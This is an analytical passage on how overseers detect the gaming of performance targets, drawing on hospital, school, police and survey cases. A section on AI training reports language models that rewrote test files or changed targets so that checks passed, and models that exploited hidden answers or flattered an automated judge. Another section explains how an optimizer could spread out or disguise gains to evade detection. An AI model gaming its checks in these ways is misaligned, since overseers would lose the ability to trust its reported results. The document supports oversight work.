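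From 2009, New Zealand's hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examines how gaming developed at four hospitals, using patient records from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with clinicians and managers.

One measure is digit preference, in this case an excess of recorded stays ending in zero. About 10 per cent of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should be exactly 360 minutes, the longest stay that meets the target. At one hospital the share reached 24 per cent in 2011, and at another it rose faster and further. Illness and treatment can't easily explain an excess at a single minute, so this is fairly direct evidence that staff adjusted the records.

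The second measure is the height of the spike just before six hours, among patients whom the hospital went on to admit:

spike = a − (b + c)/2

Here a is the percentage of these patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the deadline, and b and c are the percentages who left in the 15 minutes before that period and the 15 minutes after it. If a is 9, b is 4 and c is 2, the spike is 6 points. Only one hospital had a spike in 2009, and it was small. By 2012 three hospitals had spikes of about 4 points and the fourth had one of more than 8.

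A spike is weaker evidence of gaming than digit preference, because staff may really have hurried to move patients before the deadline. But staff at all four hospitals told interviewers, without being asked about gaming, that colleagues took patients off the computer system while the patients were still in the department. Staff also avoided breaching the target by moving patients to short-stay units, where it no longer applied.

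At one of the hospitals, 24 per cent of emergency patients in 2012 had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes. Many had been referred by a family doctor and went straight to a short-stay unit, but the hospital still counted them as emergency visits that met the target. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that this made the target significantly easier to meet. But the effect on the headline figure may have been modest. The hospital reported 97.8 per cent at the end of 2012, and if about a quarter of its patients were automatic successes, the rate for everyone else was still about 97 per cent. Moving patients to the short-stay unit just before they breached the target could have raised the figure more, and this calculation doesn't correct for that.

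An overseer checking whether spending could account for the gains would have suspected one of the two New Zealand hospitals that gamed most and probably cleared the other. The first spent the least on meeting the target, an estimated $6.44 per visit. It had few beds to move patients into and relied more on ward corridors and altered records. The second spent the most, an estimated $32.32 per visit. It had built a larger department with a short-stay unit, which both improved the service and made gaming easier.

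Patients benefited in the first 18 months, and gaming intensified afterwards, as hospitals neared the target and acquired more places to put people. This is the reverse of the order that a search for fast gains assumes. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) describes the same sequence in English emergency waits and ambulance times, and calls gaming "gilding the lily" of a genuine initial improvement. If this is typical, the last few points before a target deserve more suspicion than a rapid early rise. The worst-performing of the four hospitals, which never met the target, was also among those that gamed less.

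### When a fast gain is real

The best evidence against treating fast improvement as a sign of gaming comes from England's four-hour emergency target. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the harms critics had predicted, including gaming and neglect of work the target didn't cover.

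This is hard to reconcile with the patient survey described earlier, in which the share of patients dealt with within four hours was well below the official figure. The harms may have been too small or too scattered to appear in hospital data. Hospitals may also have exaggerated a large improvement without making anything else worse. Either way, a rapid gain across a whole country is weak evidence of gaming when the government has committed money and management attention to achieving it and put people's jobs at stake.

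Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in English waits at four hours and examined what had happened to the patients in it. Because there was no national waiting-time data from before the target and no exempt group of hospitals, they estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target, then compared treatment and deaths with what that distribution would imply. The comparison assumes that hospitals did not select which patients to speed up in a way related to their risk of dying. The patients' recorded characteristics were consistent with this assumption.

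The target shortened affected patients' waits by an estimated 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, and cut their mortality within 30 days by an estimated 14 per cent, a striking fall for such a small change in waiting. The reduction in mortality after a year was 3 per cent. The falls in deaths and waiting both varied with how ill patients were. The fall in deaths did not vary with how crowded the wards were, which mainly affected the chance of admission. Gruber and colleagues therefore attribute the lives saved to faster treatment rather than extra admissions.

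Deaths are a good independent measure here because they come from national mortality records, which a hospital can't improve by falsely recording that a patient has left. If the spike had consisted only of false departure times, there would be no reason to expect fewer deaths.

Yet some of the hospitals' response looks like gaming. They admitted more patients to meet the deadline, and the extra patients used so few resources on the wards that their admissions seem to have been placeholders. Payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by roughly 5 per cent as a result. The spike therefore included both patients who were treated faster and patients who were only reclassified. Bunching shows that a target has changed behaviour, but an overseer needs other evidence to tell whether the change helped anyone.

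### What automation does to the expected pace

All of these judgements rely on an estimate of how quickly a service can improve. An office of caseworkers is limited by recruitment, training and the number of hours in a week, but software removes most of these limits. If the benefits office installs a system that can decide simple claims in seconds, it might clear its 3,000 surplus claims over a weekend, and a fall in waiting times that would once have been implausible becomes routine.

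The office's own history is then a poor guide, and so are offices that haven't installed the system. Checking the date of the change doesn't help much either, because a software update that speeds up decisions and one that merely closes claims early would both produce a jump on the day of release.

However fast a queue shrinks, an overseer can still check where the claims went without judging what pace is plausible. If 3,000 claims have left the queue, there should be 3,000 extra decisions, each with a letter to the claimant and, where the claim succeeded, a payment. The overseer can sample these. The unreported removals from the English waiting list raise the same question of whether departures from the queue are accounted for.

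That sense can be badly wrong, even among specialists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of results. Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

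AI developers target benchmark scores, so gaming could explain some of the surprise, but it can't easily explain the rest of Todd's evidence. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. An overseer who had dismissed the benchmark gains as too fast to be true would have been wrong.

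Part of Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024, and many of the forecasts fell about halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. A public-service regulator who averages an office's record from before and after automation would make the same mistake.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark in 2025 was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The forecasts were also close on most other benchmarks, but were 20 points too low on Cybench. Baselines for automated services may therefore be usable if overseers revise them often and don't extend them more than a year or so ahead.

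Reward hacking doesn't produce a reliable pattern in ratings. If a chatbot discovered a trick that works in every conversation, its rating would jump. If the trick works only now and then, and training gradually makes it more common, the rating would climb steadily. A real gain in skill could produce either pattern, so an overseer would have to read the conversations to tell whether the chatbot had improved or found a trick.

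### How a capable optimizer can avoid these signs

Someone who knows that overseers look for sudden jumps can spread the gain out. The benefits office could use gaming to raise its score from 71 to 81 per cent in five quarterly steps of 2 points, each no larger than the usual quarterly movement. An overseer who compares the latest score with the one five quarters ago will still see a rise of 10 points. But chance changes also accumulate over that time, so the rise is only about 2.2 standard deviations instead of five. Managers who fear the ratchet effect already have a reason to release gains slowly. However, the office then has to wait more than a year for the full reward.

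A service can also falsify its response times without leaving an irregular pattern. If a control room changes late responses to exactly eight minutes, the spike is easy to spot. Scattering them between five and eight minutes avoids the spike but still leaves too few calls just after eight. Starting the clock late on every call removes that gap too. Software could do this more consistently than tired staff can, and it has no human preference for round numbers, so the absence of digit preference in an automated service's figures doesn't show that they are accurate.

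The Chicago results probably overstate how well the method would work against people who had studied it. The working paper describing it is dated December 2002, after the spring tests. Even without that knowledge, a teacher who corrected questions at random was noticeably harder to catch in the simulations than one who corrected them in a block. Jacob and Levitt suggest that a cleverer teacher would change a few answers for each pupil, choosing different questions for each one.

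Recognising a check is less useful here because a statistical test can cover every record, leaving no particular week in which to behave well. Everyone in the room knew the Chicago retest was a check, but the school had no chance to alter the answers.

The greatest weakness is that the services being measured can influence the records. In New Zealand, hospital staff entered both the arrival and departure times, and nobody outside the hospital verified them. Tenbensel and colleagues consider gaming inevitable under that design and recommend independent verification, or at least regular monitoring of spikes and digit preference. Detection alone may do little to stop gaming. In England, the inspectorate named Wiltshire's ambulance service among the worst offenders for altering times. Auditors later found that its control room had manually changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls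 between April 2005 and July 2006.

An organisation being checked may also be able to limit the check. When Chicago's principals objected to having many classes retested, the school system capped the number at any one school, which made it harder to find out whether administrators had organised the cheating. In a few cases, principals and parents refused the retest.

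## Targeted indicators that rise while untargeted ones do not

A retest like Chicago's can expose answers that were not the pupils' own. It is much less likely to expose narrow teaching, because pupils who have practised a test's usual questions will also do well on another version of it. An overseer needs a different test to find out whether they have learned the subject.

### The audit-test design

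Pupils who have learned more maths should do better on any reasonable maths test. In an audit, researchers give them a second maths test that their teachers had no reason to prepare them for, and compare the results. The official test is the targeted indicator and the audit test is the untargeted one. Education researchers use the term *score inflation* for the part of a gain on the official test that doesn't carry over to the audit test. Cheating can cause it, but so can legal coaching in the kinds of question the official test tends to use.

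Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, audited a large, poor urban school district in the United States, which they agreed not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. It reported scores as grade equivalents, so 4.3 is the score of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade.

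In 1986, third-graders at the median school scored 4.25 in maths on Test C. The next year, on the unfamiliar Test B, they scored 3.7. By 1990 the score on Test B was back to about 4.3, and the district seemed to have recovered. The researchers then gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.8, about four months behind the 1986 score on the same test.

Roughly 750 pupils took both Test B and Test C in 1990. In maths, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but at the 51st on Test C, after the researchers adjusted for Test C's older norms. A third test, which covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions, showed a similar shortfall of 15 percentile points. The researchers had first calibrated this third test in two other districts, so harder question types should not account for the difference.

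The evidence on reading was less clear. Scores on Test C had again fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median pupil did about equally well on both tests. Reading scores on Test B had barely risen since its introduction, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind and nothing at stake. Their scores were within a month of their official ones, so low effort can't easily explain a shortfall of six or seven months, although practice from the first sitting may have hidden some loss of effort. If teachers had leaked the official questions or corrected the answer sheets, scores should have dropped on the parallel form too. Coaching in Test B's style and content fits the results better, at least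 for this small and unusually high-scoring group.

### The "Texas miracle"

A much larger case comes from Texas in the 1990s, where pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the state used the results in judging teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the TAAS with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. Schools don't receive their own NAEP results, so they have little to gain from preparing for the test.

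Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on the TAAS, the state test, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, the national assessment, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the national trend. In fourth-grade maths, Texas improved considerably faster than the country on NAEP, but its TAAS gains were larger still.

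The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white pupils. On NAEP, white fourth-graders in Texas scored a full standard deviation above black fourth-graders in reading in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the TAAS, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially. Schools with many poor and minority pupils may have coached them more intensively for the TAAS. The TAAS may also have been too easy to measure the best pupils' progress, which would narrow the gap artificially. But an easy test would also hold down average gains, so this can't explain why the TAAS gains were so large.

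Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlations between these three tests and schools' TAAS scores were only −0.07 to 0.21. With 20 schools, the margin of error is wide, but not wide enough to explain this difference. The result supports the NAEP comparison, but it doesn't show how common the problem was, because the schools all came from one part of Texas and did not represent the state.

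Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that the paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict another team at the same research institute, which had praised Texas's NAEP gains. Klein and colleagues reply that the other team asked a different question and adjusted for pupils' backgrounds. The two teams could disagree about how well Texas had done on NAEP and still agree that TAAS scores had risen much faster.

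*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. Jacob, one of the two economists behind the Chicago study, then compared individual questions from the TAAS and NAEP. Differences in the skills tested and question format explained why TAAS scores had risen faster for fourth-graders in Texas, but not for eighth-graders. A gap between two tests can therefore arise because pupils really have improved at the particular things one of them covers.

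### The gap across the whole country

These studies cover one district and a few states. The best recent evidence comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). It compares two-year trends in state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, using reading and maths results for grades 4 and 8 in all 50 states and Washington, DC. It excludes periods in which a state changed its test and the pandemic period from 2019 to 2022, leaving 628 pairs of trends.

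State-test trends exceeded NAEP trends by an average of 0.05 standard deviations per two years, less than the 0.08 that two earlier studies found. Over ten years, the 0.05 gap would add up to 0.25, about as much as small classes raised third-grade reading scores in a Tennessee experiment that Klein and colleagues cite. In the periods since 2015, the average state-test score rose by 0.029 per two years while the average NAEP score fell by 0.018.

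The average gap ranged from 0.009 in 2011–13 to 0.086 in 2013–15, although the later figure uses only 26 pairs because so many states were changing tests. Since 2015 the gap has been larger in reading than in maths, the reverse of the pattern in the 1991 district. The researchers suggest that state English tests may cover skills that NAEP's reading test doesn't, and treat the gap as a description rather than as proof of inflation.

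They also measured how closely the two trends agree, which required knowing how much error each contains. A trend's reliability is the share of its variation between states that reflects real differences rather than error. The NAEP trend has a reliability of 0.45, because NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade.

State tests cover nearly everyone, so their trends look almost perfectly reliable, at 0.99, if sampling is the only source of error. But each year's test has new questions, and states rely on a limited number of repeated questions to put the scores on the same scale as last year's. An unlucky choice of repeated questions can make the whole state appear to improve. States don't publish the size of this *linking error*, so the researchers estimated it in three steps:

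1. They measured how much state-test trends differed between grades in the same state and subject. The variance was 0.0042.
2. They used NAEP to estimate how much of this came from real differences between grades. The answer was between 0.0004 and 0.0011.
3. They subtracted the second figure from the first, which left a linking-error variance of about 0.003 to 0.004.

A published estimate from one state's test implies a value of about 0.004. Including this error lowers the reliability of state-test trends to between 0.49 and 0.61 and raises the estimated correlation between the true trends from 0.58 to between 0.74 and 0.83. The two tests therefore agree fairly well about which states are improving most, even though state tests show more improvement on average.

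### Why one state's gap is mostly noise

Suppose one state's fourth-grade maths score rose by 0.15 more on its own test than on NAEP. NAEP's error has a standard deviation of about 0.047 and the state test's about 0.06, so the error in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.075. The gap is two standard errors above zero, but only 1.3 above the national average gap of 0.05. Based on figures from Reardon and colleagues, roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in such gaps is error. The best estimate of this state's true gap is therefore between 0.065 and 0.08, rather than 0.15.

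The national average is much more reliable because the errors largely cancel out. If the 327 gaps since 2015 were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.005, a tenth of the gap itself. Gaps from the same state are probably related, so the real standard error is larger, but it would have to be several times larger to put the finding in doubt. An overseer can judge a single state in the same way, by averaging its results from both subjects and both grades over three two-year periods. This would cut the error from 0.075 to about 0.02 if the errors were independent.

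Each test can also be used to improve estimates from the other. The table gives the typical error of several ways to estimate a state's true NAEP trend since 2015. The researchers report every row directly except the fourth, which is derived from their estimate of how much true trends vary.

| Estimate of the state's true NAEP trend | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| State-test trend at face value | 0.087 |
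| State-test trend minus the average gap | 0.074 |
| NAEP trend alone | 0.047 |
| Average NAEP trend, used for every state | 0.040 |
| State-test trend, shrunk towards the average | 0.033 |
| Both trends, shrunk and combined | 0.027 |

Shrinking means keeping only part of a state's difference from the average, because much of the difference is error or specific to one test. The part kept here is about a quarter, so if a state's gain on its own test was 0.10 above average, the best prediction is that its NAEP gain was about 0.026 above average.

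Much of the benefit comes from shrinking estimates toward the average. True NAEP trends differ so little between states that assuming every state is average gives a smaller error than using each state's measured trend. State tests still add useful information, and combining both measures works best. Predictions of NAEP trends for periods left out of the model had an error of 0.030 for 2022–24, but 0.048 and 0.057 for two earlier periods, slightly worse than NAEP's own error in those years. The method assumes that the relationship between the tests stays much the same, which may not hold if states start to prepare for their tests differently.

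### Objections to the comparison

A state might reasonably object that its test covers its own curriculum and NAEP doesn't. In the two-measure model described earlier, this is a claim that λ is low. Jacob's fourth-grade result shows that the objection can be right. But Klein and colleagues reply that maths and reading can't be so different in Texas from the rest of the country, and parents presumably care about maths rather than "maths as the TAAS tests it". Even if the gap consists of real learning, a rise on the state test doesn't show an equal rise in general skill.

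The objection about effort is weaker for trends than for levels. If pupils make equally little effort on NAEP every year, their scores are always too low, but the change from year to year is unaffected. But effort on the state test might increase as the stakes rise, which would raise scores without extra learning or coaching and widen the gap without teachers doing anything wrong.

In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Many researchers blamed high stakes for the inflated scores. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps argues that all but one of these tests had low stakes by the modern definition, since no law attached consequences to the results. School districts ran the tests themselves, could look at the questions beforehand and could reuse the same form for years. Phelps concludes that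 poor security causes inflation, whatever the stakes, and criticises the 1991 study for relying on an unnamed district and unnamed tests.

The complaint about anonymity is fair, because nobody else can check that district's results. But Phelps agrees that scores rose without matching gains in learning, so the warning sign is still valid. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. Locking up the question papers would deal with leaks but not with legal coaching, which is the likelier explanation for the 1991 results. Phelps notes that superintendents used the inflated scores to advertise their success. A measure can evidently become a target without any formal reward, so an overseer shouldn't assume that an indicator is untargeted just because nobody's pay depends on it.

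### Hiding the audit inside the test

A separate audit test costs money, takes up lesson time and leaves doubt about how hard pupils tried. In 2010 Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed putting the audit inside the official test instead. Most questions would be of the usual kind, but a few audit items would test the same subject in ways that coaching based on past papers wouldn't help with. Pupils wouldn't be able to tell which questions were which, so they would try equally hard on both.

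The comparison is between trends. Suppose pupils get 60 per cent of the usual questions right in the first year and 72 per cent in the fourth, while their results on the audit items go from 50 to 53 per cent. Harder audit items could explain the lower results, but not why they rose by only 3 points while results on the usual questions rose by 12. To keep the test short, the designers can give different audit items to different pupils and average the results over a school district or a state. A single class would have too few answers for a reliable estimate.

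Adding audit items to a test looks feasible, since each TAAS paper already contained trial questions that the state kept secret and didn't count towards pupils' scores. Keeping the items unpredictable is harder, because teachers will learn their style if the designers reuse it. The designers also need to include them from the test's first year, before coaching has raised scores on the usual questions. A benefits agency could do the same by adding a few checks to its routine case reviews, changing them every year and not telling offices in advance what they are.

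### Recorded crime and the crime survey

In England and Wales, the number of crimes the police record is a targeted indicator, and a national household survey provides an untargeted one. Interviewers ask a sample of people which crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. An officer who talks a victim out of making a complaint lowers recorded crime but does not change the victim's answer to the survey.

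*How Measures Drive Behaviours* (Micheli, 2014) describes a November 2014 police inspectorate report, which found that forces failed to record more than 800,000 reported crimes a year. That was about one in five of all reported crimes, and the share was about one in four for sexual offences. Inspectors heard that managers' targets for reducing crime had limited the number of crimes officers logged. A parliamentary investigation the year before had found that officers downgraded crimes and routinely asked victims not to file complaints.

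If police forces always missed the same share of reported crimes, recorded crime would be too low but its trend would be accurate. A change in that share would distort the trend. For example, if forces went from recording 90 per cent of reported crimes to 80 per cent, recorded crime would fall by 11 per cent with no change in crime. The inspectorate's estimate covers only one point in time, so it can't show how much of the earlier fall came from worse recording. The survey is better suited to that question.

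The comparison can also show when an apparent decline in performance is misleading. In the years after the inspection, recorded violence rose sharply without a matching rise in the survey, and official statisticians attributed much of the increase to better recording. Without the survey, forces that had become more honest would have appeared to be failing. The survey leaves out murder, crimes against businesses and people who don't live in ordinary households, and its sample is too small to provide much information about a rare crime in one force's area.

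### Held-out measures in AI training

Developers of AI systems can run a cleaner version of this comparison, because they can keep one measure out of training. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), language models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model received one file for its answer and another that tested the answer, and it could edit both. Training rewarded the model whenever the test passed. The researchers separately checked whether it had solved the original puzzle, and never used that result in training.

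Of eight models that went straight into this training, two learned to cheat. One of them cheated in about 60 per cent of its final attempts by changing the target to a number it could reach. The researchers then prepared the remaining models with about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2 per cent of them. Several models that had not cheated before now learned to. The worst rewrote the test file so that it always passed, and eventually cheated 96 per cent of the time. Its training score rose while its real success rate fell sharply.

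In that experiment the held-out measure was exact, so passing the test without solving the puzzle proved reward hacking. Held-out measures usually aren't exact. For ordinary programming tasks, Khalifa and colleagues warned that code can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of a simple mistake. They used another AI model to look for signs of cheating, such as answers copied from the visible tests, but its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers. Similarly, an overseer who finds a gap between two measures of a benefits office still has to look at individual cases to tell whether the office is gaming the measure.

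Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, report the same pattern without any tampering. They hid the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as an identification number. As a model learned to use it, accuracy in training rose steeply while accuracy on the test problems stalled or fluctuated. The model's written reasoning could still look plausible. To find out which answers depended on the hidden number, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model's answer became wrong too. An overseer who suspects a particular loophole in a public service could run a similar test by closing it for a random sample of cases.

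*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working AI system in which a change to the instructions, without any retraining, raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had adopted wording that the judge tended to approve, but its precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, hadn't changed. Something similar might happen if a benefits office tuned its decision letters to score well with an automated quality checker.

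### Ranking likely gamers without a second measure

When no untargeted indicator exists, the method of Chang and colleagues, introduced earlier with the example of American health insurers, offers a way to decide whom to audit first. It assumes that all insurers face the same payment rule and that each reports the diagnosis rate that best balances payment against the consequences of exaggerating. Insurers differ in how much those consequences deter them.

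With a simple choice of payment and cost, the calculation is short. Let d be the true rate of a diagnosis, x the reported rate and k the insurer's aversion to gaming. The insurer chooses x to maximise:

x − k(x − d)²

An insurer's best choice is to report x = d + 1/(2k), which exaggerates the true rate d by 1/(2k). With k = 10 the exaggeration is 5 percentage points, and with k = 30 it is 1.7. The reported rate alone doesn't show how much of it is exaggeration. But d is the same for any two insurers with the same patients, so the one that would report the higher x exaggerates more. The method compares every pair this way and ranks the insurers by how much they exaggerate.

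In simulated data with 20 insurers whose patients differed a lot, auditing the top seven on the list caught, on average, 86 per cent of the five worst gamers. A standard method that looks for unusual records caught 52 per cent, and picking seven at random would catch 35 per cent. Ranking insurers by their reported rates alone could do worse than chance, because the insurers with the healthiest patients sometimes gamed most. When all insurers had similar patients, the list's advantage over the standard method disappeared.

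The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design. The test on real Medicare claims, which ranked states instead of insurers, provides weak evidence. Its strongest positive correlation, with the share of outpatient therapy providers run for profit, was 0.29. The researchers looked at 104 statistics, and about five would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. The method also attributes every remaining difference in reporting to gaming. An insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would appear to be gaming, so a high rank justifies an audit but doesn't prove wrongdoing. Because the ranking is relative, it can't detect gaming that everyone does equally.

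### How long the sign lasts

A gap between targeted and untargeted indicators is good evidence about a whole system and, with several years of data, fairly good evidence about a large body within it. Its value against someone skilled at gaming indicators depends on whether they know which untargeted indicator is being used and on how hard it would be for them to change it.

An independent measure can be public and still be hard to game. Any American teacher can find out what the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) covers, but it samples schools, gives each pupil only some of the questions and publishes no school results, so preparing for it would take a lot of work for almost no reward. Satellite readings used to check pollution monitors on the ground are also well known and hard to influence.

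NAEP would lose this protection if the government paid schools bonuses for their NAEP scores, and the gap could then close even if pupils had learned nothing more. An overseer who acts on an untargeted indicator should therefore give less weight to its later agreement with the targeted one than to agreement from before anyone knew the untargeted indicator mattered.

Some kinds of gaming leave no gap between the targeted and independent measures. For example, keeping weaker pupils out of both tests raises both scores. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from testing during the 1990s, which may have inflated even its modest NAEP gains. The best defence against this is to check who took each test.

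The effort needed to move a second indicator is a less dependable protection against gaming when software is involved. A teacher has a limited number of lessons and can't coach for ten tests at once, but a developer can train a system on every published indicator at the same time. The held-out measures in the 2026 experiments stayed informative because the models never received a reward for them. An overseer of an automated benefits office would need to keep at least one measure away from both the software and the people who tune it, and replace that measure once those people have seen enough of its results to start tuning towards it.

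## How satisfaction scores rise without better service

An overseer cannot use a satisfaction score as an independent check on a service, because the service talks to the people who supply the score and often decides whom to ask, when, and how to word the questions. Each of these choices can raise the score while the service stays the same.

### Who receives the survey and who replies

Suppose 1,000 people bring a case to the benefits office in one quarter. The office resolves 800 of the cases, and 648 of the people who brought them are satisfied. Of the 200 people whose cases it doesn't resolve, 62 are satisfied.

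| People surveyed | Satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 710 of 1,000 | 71% |
| Only people whose case the office resolved | 648 of 800 | 81% |

The office can produce the whole ten-point rise by leaving 200 people with open cases off the survey list. This may sound reasonable, since it seems odd to ask people about a case that isn't finished. A survey at the end of a phone call has the same weakness, because it leaves out callers who hung up before anyone answered.

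The office can also survey everyone and influence who replies. If 30 per cent of each group, satisfied and dissatisfied, reply, the score is still 71. Now suppose staff personally ask callers to fill in the survey after pleasant calls but not after difficult ones, and the reply rate stays at 30 per cent among satisfied people but is only 17 per cent among dissatisfied people. The score rises to 81. The overall response rate falls only from 30 to 26 per cent, which an overseer could easily attribute to survey fatigue.

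A change in the mix of respondents can also raise scores, though by less. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) describes an Australian survey in which 63 per cent of men and 53 per cent of women trusted public services. With a gap of that size, increasing the share of men in the sample from 50 to 60 per cent would raise the overall figure by one percentage point, even if nobody's opinion changed. Analysts can correct for this by weighting the answers to match the population, but weighting helps much less when the missing people differ from the respondents only in being unhappy.

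Scores can also rise by chance, which matters when money depends on them. In Chile, agencies can earn performance pay for meeting agreed targets. About 60,000 people answered the country's 2024 government satisfaction survey across 68 agencies, or roughly 880 per agency. With a random sample of that size and a score near 80 per cent, chance alone can move the score by almost 4 points from one year to the next. An agency that just meets a target of 2 extra points may therefore not have improved its service.

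### When the office asks, and what people expected

An early survey reaches people before they know the outcome, as when the benefits office surveyed claimants at the end of a friendly call. A survey right after a quick repair has a similar flaw. If a council clears dumped rubbish and phones the resident the next day, the resident will honestly report being satisfied, even if the rubbish is back a week later.

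People also judge a service against what they expected. Gregg Van Ryzin, in *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services*, used a New York City survey to test a model from consumer research called expectancy disconfirmation. Satisfaction depended on residents' expectations, and especially on how the service compared with them. A simple version of the model is:

satisfaction = a + bP + c(P − E)

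Here P is the performance the user experiences, E is the performance they expected, and a, b and c are constants, with b and c positive. If P stays the same and the office lowers E, satisfaction rises. For example, the office could tell claimants to expect a decision in eight weeks and still decide in six. An exaggerated warning raises the score more than an accurate one, though an accurate one would help people plan.

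The model also implies that a real improvement can raise satisfaction only temporarily. Once claimants come to expect three-week decisions, their satisfaction may drift back towards its old level. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that a service has not improved.

An office can also raise its satisfaction score by changing the wording of its survey or its published results. It can ask whether the adviser was polite instead of whether the problem was solved, or publish the share of respondents who were at least "fairly satisfied" instead of the share who were "very satisfied".

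People use rating scales differently, even when the questions are worded identically. Sun (2018), in a study of satisfaction with urban public services in China, corrected for this with anchoring vignettes, short fictional cases that every respondent rates. If one person rates a mediocre case "good" and another rates it "poor", the analyst can use that difference to put their ratings of their own city on a common scale. The correction noticeably changed cities' scores and rankings. Satisfaction with the local environment was lower where fine-particle pollution was higher, as expected if residents were judging real conditions. Some of the apparent mismatch between satisfaction and quality may therefore come from how people use the scale.

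### Whether users can tell good service from bad

Even a well-run survey records only what users can notice. A claimant knows how long the decision took but may not know whether the office calculated the payment correctly.

In *Are there sensible ways to analyze and use subjective indicators* (1979) and a better-known companion paper, Stipak warned local governments against treating citizens' ratings as measures of service quality. In data from the Los Angeles area, satisfaction with local services had little relation to objective measures of them. But in 2008 Van Ryzin and colleagues found that New York residents' ratings of street cleanliness broadly agreed with the grades trained observers were already giving the streets.

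The type of service probably accounts for some of the difference. Anyone walking down a street can see litter, but few residents can judge how well the police investigate burglaries. An overseer using the two-measure model would therefore have to estimate λ separately for each service.

Medical care is hard for patients to judge, and the evidence conflicts. In 2012 Joshua Fenton and colleagues analysed nearly 52,000 American adults. After adjustment for health and other characteristics, the most satisfied quarter had a 26 per cent higher death rate than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost about 9 per cent more. One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs. But the study was observational, and very ill people may see their doctors more often and value them more, in ways the adjustment missed. The 26 per cent estimate also had a wide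 margin of error, from 5 to 53 per cent.

Most other work points in the opposite direction. Cathal Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in 2013 and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. In 2015 Thomas Tsai and colleagues found lower surgical death rates and fewer readmissions at the American hospitals with the most satisfied patients.

These results are compatible, because Fenton compared patients and Tsai compared hospitals. A well-managed hospital may have both attentive nurses and few infections, so hospitals with satisfied patients tend to have better outcomes. A doctor at that hospital can still please a patient with an antibiotic that does no good. The score may be a fair guide to which hospitals are better as long as nobody is paid for satisfaction, but such payments make prescribing unnecessary antibiotics a way to earn money.

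### Rating inflation

Scores can also rise because the people giving them lower their standards. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) studied an online labour market where employers rate the people they hire. Ratings had risen so much that many were at the top of the scale. Some of the rise came from employers being more satisfied, but the researchers attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of it to lower standards.

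In their explanation, ratings can inflate without anyone planning it. An employer who gives a bad rating may face an argument or feel guilty about harming someone's livelihood, so a mildly disappointed employer gives four stars instead of three. As others do the same, future employers start to read four stars as a sign of trouble. Four stars then does as much harm as three once did, so the disappointed employer gives five.

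The researchers could test this because the market suddenly made employers' private feedback public. Employers had been candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it was public. Better work could explain a gradual rise, but it is unlikely to explain why inflation began just when the feedback became public. *Reputation Inflation* (2022), by the same researchers, reports that average seller ratings rose over time in five online marketplaces, so the pattern isn't peculiar to one company.

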